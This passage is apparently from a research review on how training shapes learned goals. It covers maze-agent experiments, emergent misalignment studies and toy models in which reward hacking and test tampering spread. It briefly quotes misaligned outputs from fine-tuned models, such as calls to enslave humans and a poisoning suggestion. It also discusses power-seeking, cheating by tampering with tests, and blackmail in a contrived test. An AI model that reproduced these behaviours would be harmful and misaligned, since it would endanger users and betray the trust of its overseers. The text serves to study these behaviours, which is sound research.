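| Episodes | Penalty on the simple policy for its regret | Penalty on the complex policy for its complexity | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,865 | Simple |
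| 43,000 | 2,150 | 2,160 | Almost even |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,331 | Complex |

These penalties are logarithms, so the learner changes its preference quickly. It favours the complex policy by about 90 to 1 only 100 episodes after the balance point. Halving the regret gap from 0.05 to 0.025 raises *n*\* to about 93,000. These thresholds are calculated from invented regret gaps, and nobody observed a switch at 43,000 or 93,000 episodes.

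The formula may explain the results with rare counterexamples. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of at most α, the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere. When α is small, δG is small too, so a simple corner-seeking policy can remain favoured for a very long time. More training should reduce the share of counterexamples needed, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish. That game may have needed fewer counterexamples than the corner game because its gap in complexity was smaller. Testing this would require measuring LLCs in both games.

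The theorem behind the formula requires that no possible episode earn more than the best policy's expected reward from the same starting point, which rules out most games where an agent can get lucky. For a suboptimal policy, Elliott and colleagues need a further condition, which may have to be checked case by case. The comparison between a simple, flawed policy and a better one depends on this condition.

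### The mouse on the 13 × 13 grid

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner. The 13 × 13 grid has a wall around the edge and no maze inside, leaving 121 open squares. The mouse and the cheese can be placed on these squares in 14,520 ways, few enough to calculate the exact regret of any policy. Here the mixing parameter α is the probability that the cheese starts on a random square. Otherwise, it starts in the top left corner. The mouse receives a reward of γ^(*T*−1) for reaching the cheese after *T* steps, where γ is slightly below 1, so taking longer reduces the reward.

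Training did not improve the policy smoothly. After starting out moving at random, the mouse settled into one pattern of behaviour for a long time and then changed quickly to another. Elliott and colleagues sorted these patterns into phases:

- In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
- In phase 2a, it takes a shortest path to the top left corner and ignores the cheese.
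- In phase 2b, it also heads for the corner, but it passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on a shortest path there.
- In phase 3, it takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever that is.

With α = 0, the cheese was always in the corner, and the mouse learned to seek the corner and kept doing so after the cheese was moved. With α = 1, the mouse had no reason to favour the corner, and the corner phases did not appear. At values in between, a typical run went from phase 1 to phase 2b and then to phase 3. Stopping such a run during phase 2b would leave a mouse that preferred the corner, though more training would have produced one that sought the cheese.

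Elliott and colleagues predicted from the theory that regret would fall in sudden drops and that the LLC would rise at each drop. They estimated LLCs for 25 models trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, which they chose because most runs with these settings showed both transitions. The average LLC was 28.4 in phase 1, 126.2 in phase 2b and 328.7 in phase 3. The estimates varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 85 in phase 3, but the order of the phases was clear. The successful prediction about the LLC was more informative than the one about regret, because researchers had seen sudden stages in reinforcement learning before.

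It is a qualitative success, about the direction of a change. Elliott and colleagues did not use the formula to calculate when the mouse would switch and then check the date. They did fit an equation to the observed timing of the move from phase 1 to phase 2b:

steps = −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 training steps, and its worst error in any run was about 9%. But the researchers chose its three coefficients to match the timings, so it summarizes the results rather than predicting them from free energy.

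In the fitted equation, a higher γ delays the switch, as the free energy formula would suggest. On the top row, a phase 1 mouse wastes half its moves bumping into the wall. If the cheese is ten squares to the left, this lowers expected reward by about 0.19 when γ is 0.97, but only about 0.09 when γ is 0.99, so the regret gap is smaller. The coefficient of α is harder to explain. Elliott and colleagues had reasoned that a higher α gives the mouse more incentive to leave phase 1, yet it leaves later, so the timing must depend on something besides that incentive.

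Another result makes it harder to assign each goal a single level of complexity. During phase 3, the LLC gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, apparently because SGD was moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. The LLC describes a particular set of parameters, so two networks that pursue cheese equally well can have different LLCs. Comparing the complexity of two goals therefore requires choosing a network to represent each.

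It is unknown how closely SGD follows the Bayesian learner, which weighs all of parameter space at once. SGD moves from one parameter setting to the next using only the local slope. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship an open problem and treat the theory as a source of predictions to test.

The theory also did not produce the list of goals. Elliott and colleagues took the game from earlier work in which mice had learned to seek the corner, and they identified the phases by looking at many training runs. The formula could in principle forecast the threshold at which one known policy replaces another, which is a demanding prediction, but so far the experiments have confirmed only that the more complex policies come later. For α = 0, they have not confirmed even that. Corner-seeking and cheese-seeking then have the same regret, so the formula would favour whichever has the lower LLC.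 But the LLCs measured at α = 0.6 do not carry over, because the LLC depends on the regret function and Elliott and colleagues' argument for comparing values across different settings of α excludes zero.

They also make a conjecture about more capable systems. Suppose developers train an agent in many environments. The best policy would recognize each environment and do what works there. But acquiring resources or control might help in most of them, and a policy that always started by doing so might be simpler to represent than thousands of tailored strategies. The Bayesian learner could then favor the power-seeking policy despite its higher regret.

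The 13 × 13 grid has no resources to acquire, so the experiment does not test the conjecture. To support it, researchers would need to estimate the LLC and regret of both kinds of policy in environments where resources matter. The formula also implies that enough further training would favour the tailored strategies, provided they earn more reward. If acquiring resources did not reduce reward in training, more episodes of the same kind would not help.

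### Predicting preferences from an agent's history

Free energy is little help in distinguishing two goals that earn the same reward unless someone can measure their LLCs. Brown and Young studied this case by looking for regularities in the preferences of their maze agents, which had learned to reach either one object or two in turn. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that had never been goals. Training an agent only on red crosses gives it no reason to prefer a blue cross to a red ring, or the reverse.

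The agents' preferences were nonetheless fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object using three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross shape mattered most.

To predict these preferences from training alone, they assume that an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level, and more salient features gain more. Suppose all features are equally salient and the level is 2. An agent trained on red crosses ends with a value of 1 for red and 1 for crosses. If it then trains on red pluses, red already supplies 1 of the 2, and the two features split the remaining 1 equally, so red rises to 1.5 and pluses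 to 0.5. The agent will then prefer a blue cross to a blue plus, even though it was trained on pluses more recently. Brown and Young saw both effects in real agents. Early goals persisted, and when agents already valued one feature of an object, they learned less about its new features.

The same rule reproduces the delivery robot's scores of 0.1 for a parcel and 0.9 for a mat. Brown and Young drew partly on a 1972 model of animal conditioning. Once researchers have estimated the saliences from trained networks, such a model can predict how much a reward strengthens each of two tendencies, which the comparison with conditioning alone cannot do.

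The model's main weakness as a theory of inductive bias is that its saliences come from watching agents, not from the architecture or the update rule, so a new kind of network would need new measurements. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without distracting objects in the maze, but it also worked for agents trained with them. However, a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effects of order very accurately. It is the best example in this section of predicting which named goal an agent will learn, though only for one type of maze and one type of network.

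Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and other experiments suggest that the seed can matter a lot. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a simpler version of the task, varying only the seed. When these agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, many went for the line and others for the gem.

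The choice often depended on which colour channel an agent used. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent that had learned to find the yellow line by its green component would also approach a green line. This explains only part of the variation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed. One of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated the maze well. A forecast based on the training procedure could at best have given the odds of getting such an agent, so its owner would have had to test it to learn its preference.

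## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

Unlike the maze agents, a language model has learned something about how helpful assistants, con artists and film villains talk before fine-tuning starts. If the new training data fit more than one of these characters, the outcome may depend more on pretraining than on SGD. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

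### Six thousand flawed replies

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident and reported it in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The researchers wanted to know whether the model could describe its own habits. It rated its code's security 15 out of 100. It also rated its own alignment only 40 out of 100, so they started asking it about other things.

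When asked for three philosophical thoughts, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o answered that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never did.

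In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described the control experiments. Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason showed almost none, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving flawed code to a trusting beginner without disclosing the flaw. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and that model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

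The effect appeared even after training on lists of numbers that included 666, 911 and others with bad associations, but only when the test questions had a format similar to that of the training prompts.

Fine-tuning on the same insecure code affected models differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo became misaligned less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 more often. GPT-4o mini hardly became misaligned at all unless the request was for code. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what makes a hidden flaw malicious. If so, the outcome depends on what the model knew before fine-tuning. But these models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier training.

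Other researchers have since produced higher rates by training models on bad advice written in ordinary language. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for models trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice, measured on 168 questions outside the training subject.

### What experts expected

Before publishing, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones hidden among them, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a post by Evans that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted the effect.

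This result reflects poorly on the state of prediction in early 2025. Despite years of work on simplicity bias and parameter-space volume, the researchers judged the outcome unlikely even though it was on the list and they did not have to think of it themselves. However, Evans calls the exercise "a little survey", and it tested researchers' intuitions rather than any worked-out theory of SGD. The researchers also rated their surprise, which is much less precise than giving probabilities.

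After publication, many people said the result was obvious. Mowshowitz thinks most of them were misremembering what they had believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted it, and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities had become linked to one another.

People did better at forecasting once they knew about the effect. Some suspected that fine-tuning had simply reversed what GPT-4o learned in OpenAI's later training. If so, a base model, which has had no such training, should not show the effect. Mowshowitz doubted this, since OpenAI had presumably never trained GPT-4o to avoid the number 666, and he proposed testing a base model. When he consulted Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, it gave an 85% chance that the effect would appear there. By April, Evans's team had found the effect in base models, which were more misaligned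 than models trained to follow instructions when the questions had the same format.

### Why the misbehaviour spreads

Evans explains the effect by treating the assistant as a character that the model plays. A helpful assistant would hardly ever hide a flaw in a beginner's code, while a malicious one might do it often, so each training example makes the character slightly more malicious. An assistant that was malicious when writing code but kind otherwise would also fit the training data, but such a character would be very odd, and pretraining text contains few, if any, examples of one.

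Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially gives the assistant a 98.99% chance of being helpful, a 1% chance of being generally malicious, and a 0.01% chance of being malicious only about code. A helpful assistant hides a flaw in 1% of its replies, and either kind of malicious assistant does so in 50%. By Bayes's rule, after three flawed replies the probability that the assistant is generally malicious rises to about 98.9%. This remains 100 times the probability that it is malicious only about code, however much more flawed code the model sees, because the two kinds of malicious assistant write the same code. That ratio comes entirely from pretraining, just as a linear model's starting weights determine whatever its training data leave open.

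The calculation correctly predicts the direction of the change but overestimates its size. After 6,000 examples, it assigns almost no probability to a helpful assistant, but the real model still answered acceptably most of the time. Evans describes a mixture in which the old helpful character sometimes answers and various malicious ones sometimes do. The share of misaligned answers also rose gradually during training, and was higher when a question looked like a coding task. SGD on a large network evidently does not choose one character and discard the rest.

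The insecure code data contained no examples of good behaviour on other subjects. Such examples would have discouraged the model from becoming malicious in general. Evans compares this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills during new training. Forgetting could weaken the assistant's helpful character even if training did not strengthen a malicious one, and experiments with harmless training data suggest that forgetting plays some part.

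### Persona features

If Evans is right, researchers should be able to find something inside the model that corresponds to a malicious character and predates fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they assumed that the representations that matter for generalization form during pretraining.

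Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. Every data set caused broad misalignment. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity. Ten stood out, and the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

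Adding the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad answers, which shows that the feature has a causal role. The rise in its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Wang and colleagues think that SGD amplifies the persona because it makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable, and that this also amplifies the persona's other traits.

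In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features in four open-weight models that produced misalignment rates of up to 62% when artificially activated. They searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the idea that the features originate in pretraining, though the decisive test would be to train a model without those stories and see whether the effect disappears.

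The effect can occur without anyone showing the model bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written reply. They take this to suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" for a model that already represents it. A version of the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

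This experiment also tested the effect of the starting model more cleanly than the comparison between GPT models did. A version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the standard version when trained with the same kind of reward. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, though, leaving out the earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. People worry most about reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the initial model may matter more there than in supervised fine-tuning.

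Persona features could also help predict misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad examples, while misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature gives early warning, but using it still requires fine-tuning the model first and knowing which feature to watch.

They partly removed the need for that knowledge by ranking features by how much their activity on the fine-tuning data had changed, without using any of the questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were in the top 100. A developer who had never heard of emergent misalignment could in principle have read that list and become suspicious. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to generating candidates for what a model has learned, instead of choosing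 among candidates that someone supplied.

### A search for a narrower solution

Pretraining may provide the malicious character, but SGD could still be the reason fine-tuning reaches it when a narrower solution is available. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by varying the learning schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice, using schedules that shrank the step size smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

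The researchers looked for two runs in which the one that fitted the training data better also behaved better on unrelated questions. A large difference in behaviour would mean that training on the bad financial advice could produce at least two quite different models, like the robot that seeks parcels and the one that seeks mats, and that the schedule could affect which one emerged. With only 24 questions, the largest difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale, but most of that was noise. With 200 or more questions, it fell to between 2 and 5 points. In general, runs that fitted the bad advice better behaved worse on the unrelated questions.

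The search found no strong alternative, as one would expect if the path of training mattered little here. But the search was fairly mild. It used one model and one data set, and the loss curves mostly ended up close together. All the runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Replacing SGD with Muon was a much bigger change, and in a small network it switched which of two cues the network relied on.

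A narrow solution exists, since the model with the trigger learned to confine its misbehaviour when the data favoured doing so. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. This is a claim about inductive bias, and the learning schedules did nothing to overcome that bias.

### Predicting which answers will go wrong

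Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could show which of its answers would worsen most. They recorded the activity as the model read each question and measured how strongly it pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a formula to predict the harmlessness score of the model's answers after fine-tuning from these 150 numbers, and tested it on questions they hadn't used for fitting.

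The ranges in the table cover activity from both the pretrained model and the instruction-following model, summarized in two ways. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for, and errors are in points out of 100.

| Training data and test questions | Typical error when guessing the average score | Typical error using earlier activity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, 1,414 general questions | About 26.5 | 19.7 to 20.6 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
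| Risky financial advice, 320 questions about harm | About 24 | 16.4 to 17.5 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| Insecure code, 320 questions about harm | About 24 | 18.6 to 20.8 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The formula therefore reduces a typical error of about 25 points by roughly 3 to 8 points. The relationship is moderately strong, and it is not due to chance, because the formula lost its predictive power when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores at random.

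The formula is a poor forecast because fitting it requires the fine-tuned model's scores on most of the questions. It can fill in missing scores for a model that has already been trained and tested, but it can't predict whether a planned fine-tuning run would cause misalignment. Brown and Young's formula for maze agents did more, because it predicted the preferences of agents with a different kind of training history. To count as predicting outcomes in advance, a formula fitted to a model trained on financial advice would also have to work for a model trained on, say, insecure code.

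Some of its success may also come from the questions rather than the model's dispositions. A request for ways to make a quick buck is more likely to get harmful answers than a request for dinner guests. The pretrained model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the scores after fine-tuning, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true forecast in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt, before fine-tuning, was from its average activity on the training prompts. The smaller this distance, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would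 mean a perfect ordering.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' formula, distance does not have to be fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores, although Li and colleagues did choose the best-performing layer of the network afterwards. They also averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation. This removes much of the noise, so distance would predict any single answer less accurately. They kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, but the correlation was just as strong in a test without this filter.

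So if the effect occurs, distance can predict where it will be worst. It does not predict how strong the effect will be, or that a model trained on insecure code will praise Nazis rather than just write bad software. Li and colleagues also added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which did not change its meaning but could move the evilness score by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance was almost no help in predicting these shifts in score.

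### Is there an evil persona?

Li and colleagues think that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from training data and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data. The instructed models were, if anything, more evil on average, but their behaviour had no consistent relation to how far a prompt was from any training data.

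The form of the data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content either as requests for advice or as code to complete, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

They also extracted from each fine-tuned model a direction in its internal activity associated with misaligned answers. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical advice direction from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28%.

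These results are strong evidence against a single mechanism that turns on malice the same way in every model, but weaker evidence against the persona explanation. Evans had already reported that misaligned answers were more common when questions looked like the training data, which is compatible with personas because fine-tuning could make a malicious character more likely in some contexts than in others. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active after training on both code and advice, though in GPT-4o rather than the open models that Li and colleagues used. Distance also doesn't explain the finding that originally surprised people, which is that malice spreads instead of incompetence.

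The inconsistency of these models fits Belrose and Pope's view of goals as summaries of habits better than it fits the view that a model plans toward a hidden objective. A model that gives a murderous answer one time in five and a pleasant one otherwise is not pursuing any goal very steadily. But nearly all of this evidence comes from single answers to questions, which would reveal little about an objective even if the model had one.

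### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice and reproduced the misalignment. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again when risky training resumed.

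Response length thus explains the apparently quick and lasting cure, but not the misalignment itself. Rao and colleagues still conclude that the effect is brittle and that earlier work may have overstated its robustness. Their evidence comes from one model and mainly one data set, but it is a reason to recheck other reports of quick cures, such as Wang and colleagues' finding that 120 examples of secure code restored GPT-4o's alignment.

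Training examples may not need to be explicitly bad to cause misalignment. *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. It compares these figures with an earlier rate of 4.01% for explicitly bad code. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on the highest-rated chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. If good chemistry answers have a similar effect, a villainous character in the training data can't fully explain the misalignment. Some of it may come from models forgetting earlier safety training.

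Some of the apparent damage may be measurement error. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, appeared misaligned by the usual test after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. A manual check of the answers found that the test had counted several types of response that should not qualify as emergent misalignment. Another language model usually grades the answers, and in the study by Li and colleagues its scores correlated at only about 0.6 with a human's. Misalignment rates near 5% therefore need careful interpretation, but bad grading is a much less plausible explanation for rates around 30%, or for the lack of misalignment in controls trained on secure code.

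### Where Gemini's behaviour comes from

All these experiments involve unusual training data. In June 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a comparison closer to normal development. The team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

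The two kinds of model behaved in "remarkably similar" ways. The tests covered choices in alignment dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The team also compared responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The team had not expected the similarity, and it warns against applying the result to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

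For these models, a developer could have forecast most of the measured behaviour by testing the version that existed before reinforcement learning. Such a forecast would be useful and require no theory of SGD, but it would not explain why the behaviour arose. The comparison also does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of supervised fine-tuning, since every model had both. Reinforcement learning can still change a model's character a great deal, as it did with o3-mini when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

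In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team reported that when supervised fine-tuning causes a bad trait, removing the examples that display it often works "surprisingly poorly", and considered seven possible reasons. The team examined three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Developers can inspect every example in a fine-tuning set, but they can't yet reliably tell which ones a trait depends on.

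## Measurements of reinforcement learning in large language models

Reinforcement learning seems to have had little effect on Gemini's measured behaviour, but it made o3-mini broadly misaligned when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Some researchers predict such changes with the behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025. In this model, a pattern of thought, such as a habit of working out what a grader will check, becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Patterns that were already likely before that training have an advantage. The reasoning resembles Bayesian updating, with the earlier stages of training as the prior.

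In this model, motivations are only a way to predict what an AI does. Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that the network contains a separate part for each motivation. The model is therefore equally easy to use whether one regards goals as summaries of habits or as causes of behavior.

### How quickly a trait spreads

A trait is a recognizable pattern of behaviour or reasoning whose frequency researchers can track during training. Suppose a trait appears in a share p of a model's attempts, and attempts that show it earn Δ more reward on average. In the simplest case, training adjusts the log-odds of the trait, z = log[p/(1 − p)]. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of expected reward with respect to z is p(1 − p)Δ, and z rises at that rate. Converting back to p brings in the same factor again:

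dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²Δ

Here the step size is 1. Suppose a model can honestly solve 80% of its coding tasks but could always pass by tampering with the tests. Tampering earns an average reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.8, so Δ is 0.2. If the model tampers half the time, p grows at a rate of 0.0125. If it tampers 1% of the time, p grows at about 0.00002, about 640 times slower. Tampering takes about 540 units of time to rise from 1% to 50% of attempts, and about 5,060 if it starts at 0.1%.

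Biologists describe natural selection with a similar formula, the replicator equation. For two types whose rates of reproduction differ by Δ, the share p of the faster type grows at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ, with one factor of p(1 − p) instead of the policy gradient's two. The faster type then takes about 23 units of time to reach 50% from 1%, and about 35 from 0.1%. Starting at a tenth of the share therefore takes about 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation, but more than nine times as long under the policy gradient. If real training behaves like the simple case, a model's habits before reinforcement learning matter more than the comparison with natural selection would suggest. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that some policy gradients do take the replicator form, so the difference depends on the method.

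Sampling makes rare traits even more dependent on luck, because reinforcement learning typically trains language models on small groups of attempts at the same task. If a trait appears in 1% of attempts, a group of eight will have no example of it to reinforce about 92% of the time.

### Two motives with the same reward

The delivery robot gets the same reward for going to parcels as for going to mats, so Δ between those two traits is zero. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, shows that in a simple model, reinforcement learning still changes the ratio between two equally rewarded actions. The policy chooses among several actions, each with its own adjustable score. The update to a score is proportional to both the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than average, and how often the policy takes it. Two equally good actions have the same advantage, but the more frequent one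 gets the larger update. The ratio of the more frequent action to the less frequent one therefore keeps growing as long as the policy sometimes takes a worse action.

Suppose the robot starts reinforcement learning by going to the mat in 12% of attempts and to the parcel in 8%, and failing in the other 80%. Geodesic's equations predict that when failures are down to 5%, it will go to the mat in 77% of attempts and to the parcel in 18%. When failures reach 1%, the figures are about 89% and 10%. Training here turns a small initial preference into a large one, whereas in the two-weight linear model it preserved whatever difference the starting weights had made.

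This gives a forecast about a learned goal from the rates of two behaviours before training. But it assumes that each action has its own score, whereas in a language model the same parameters affect nearly everything the model does. Geodesic offers the results as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

Chance also affects which action training favours. When Geodesic simulated training with finite samples and equal starting rates for the two good actions, different runs ended up favouring different actions, depending on which one the policy happened to sample first. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation. So even a developer who understood the training procedure perfectly might be able to predict only the probability of each outcome, as with the agents that differed only in their random seed.

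Geodesic also simulated a policy choosing between honest work, with a reward of 0.8, and cheating, with a reward of 1. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the policy first learned to work honestly. With further training it switched to cheating, which was the only way left to raise its reward. Whether an engineer concluded that this set-up produces honest work or cheating would therefore have depended on how long they trained the policy.

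A last version replaces actions with motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one succeed at the task equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere, and a third motive fails at the task. Runs with different initial mixtures of the two successful motives had identical training curves, but only the runs that started with more of the aligned motive generalized well, so a forecaster could not have used the reward records to predict which runs would do so.

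### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking means acting on what the model believes its grader will reward, rather than doing the task as intended. Turner argued that a network trained with reward need not come to want reward. The online essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when such a network would at least come to reason about reward.

The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the AI thinks about how it will be graded and acts accordingly. Otherwise it uses a local skill, meaning know-how for that sort of task. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score, and the AI gets better at whichever it uses more. The outcome depends on three quantities:

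- The skill gap is the difference between the two approaches' success rates at the start.
- Learnability is how fast an approach improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much practice in one environment affects the others, both in how well the AI uses an approach and in how often it does so.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill because it starts out more successful. If the two start out equally successful, reward-seeking can still win by improving quickly enough to pull ahead before the AI settles on the local skill.

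Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over local skills, because reward-seeking may transfer better between environments. Learning to guess what an automatic grader checks might help with both spreadsheet and physics tasks, whereas learning to lay out a spreadsheet doesn't help with physics. To use invented figures, if 10% of any improvement in reward-seeking transfers to every other environment, but only 1% of any improvement in local skill does, then training in 100 environments instead of one improves reward-seeking 10.9 times as fast and local skill about twice as fast.

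The essay mainly predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it took for reward-seeking to dominate. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the relationship between initial rarity and the number of environments needed was close to a straight line. This trade-off may arise because rare traits grow slowly. The pattern held when some environments were more alike than others, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

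The prediction depends heavily on these two conditions, and nobody has measured either in a frontier model. Some readers of the essay had doubts about them. One pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking, so a preference for general methods could equally favour careful reasoning, which developers want. The same reader suggested that reward-seeking might depend on skill at the specific task, since knowing that the grader rewards correct proofs doesn't help an AI that can't prove anything. The toy model rules this out by assuming that practice at one approach never improves the other. Its author calls that assumption unrealistic and proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure how much skill transfers between the approaches.

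It is also unclear which motive counts as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward as one of a family of simple motives that training would favour to about the same degree. If training reinforces several motives equally, the result would depend on how common each was beforehand, as it did for the robot with its mats and parcels.

### The Price equation

The trait-rate formula covers a single trait that itself earns reward. A trait can also spread because it accompanies something else that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for this. They treat every pair of a prompt and a response as a member of a population. The trait score *s* measures how much of the trait a pair shows, and the trait level T is the average score over everything the model might produce. A training step makes some pairs more likely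 and others less. The weight ω of a pair is its new probability divided by its old one, so ω averages 1. The change in the trait level is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both taken over the model's outputs before the step. The covariance is positive if the responses that became more likely are also the ones that show more of the trait. Soubki and colleagues call it the selection term. The other part, the transmission term, covers changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for anything that can be read off the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. But it may not be zero for a trait measured inside the network, because training can change how the network represents things.

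Suppose a model answers 60% of its questions correctly. It repeats the user's own guess in half of its correct answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, so it repeats the guess in 40% of all answers. A training step then raises the share of correct answers to 66% without changing the rate of repetition among correct or wrong answers. Correct answers get a weight of 1.1 and wrong ones 0.85, and the covariance between weight and repetition is 0.015. Repetition of the user's guess therefore rises to 41.5%, although the grader didn't score it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

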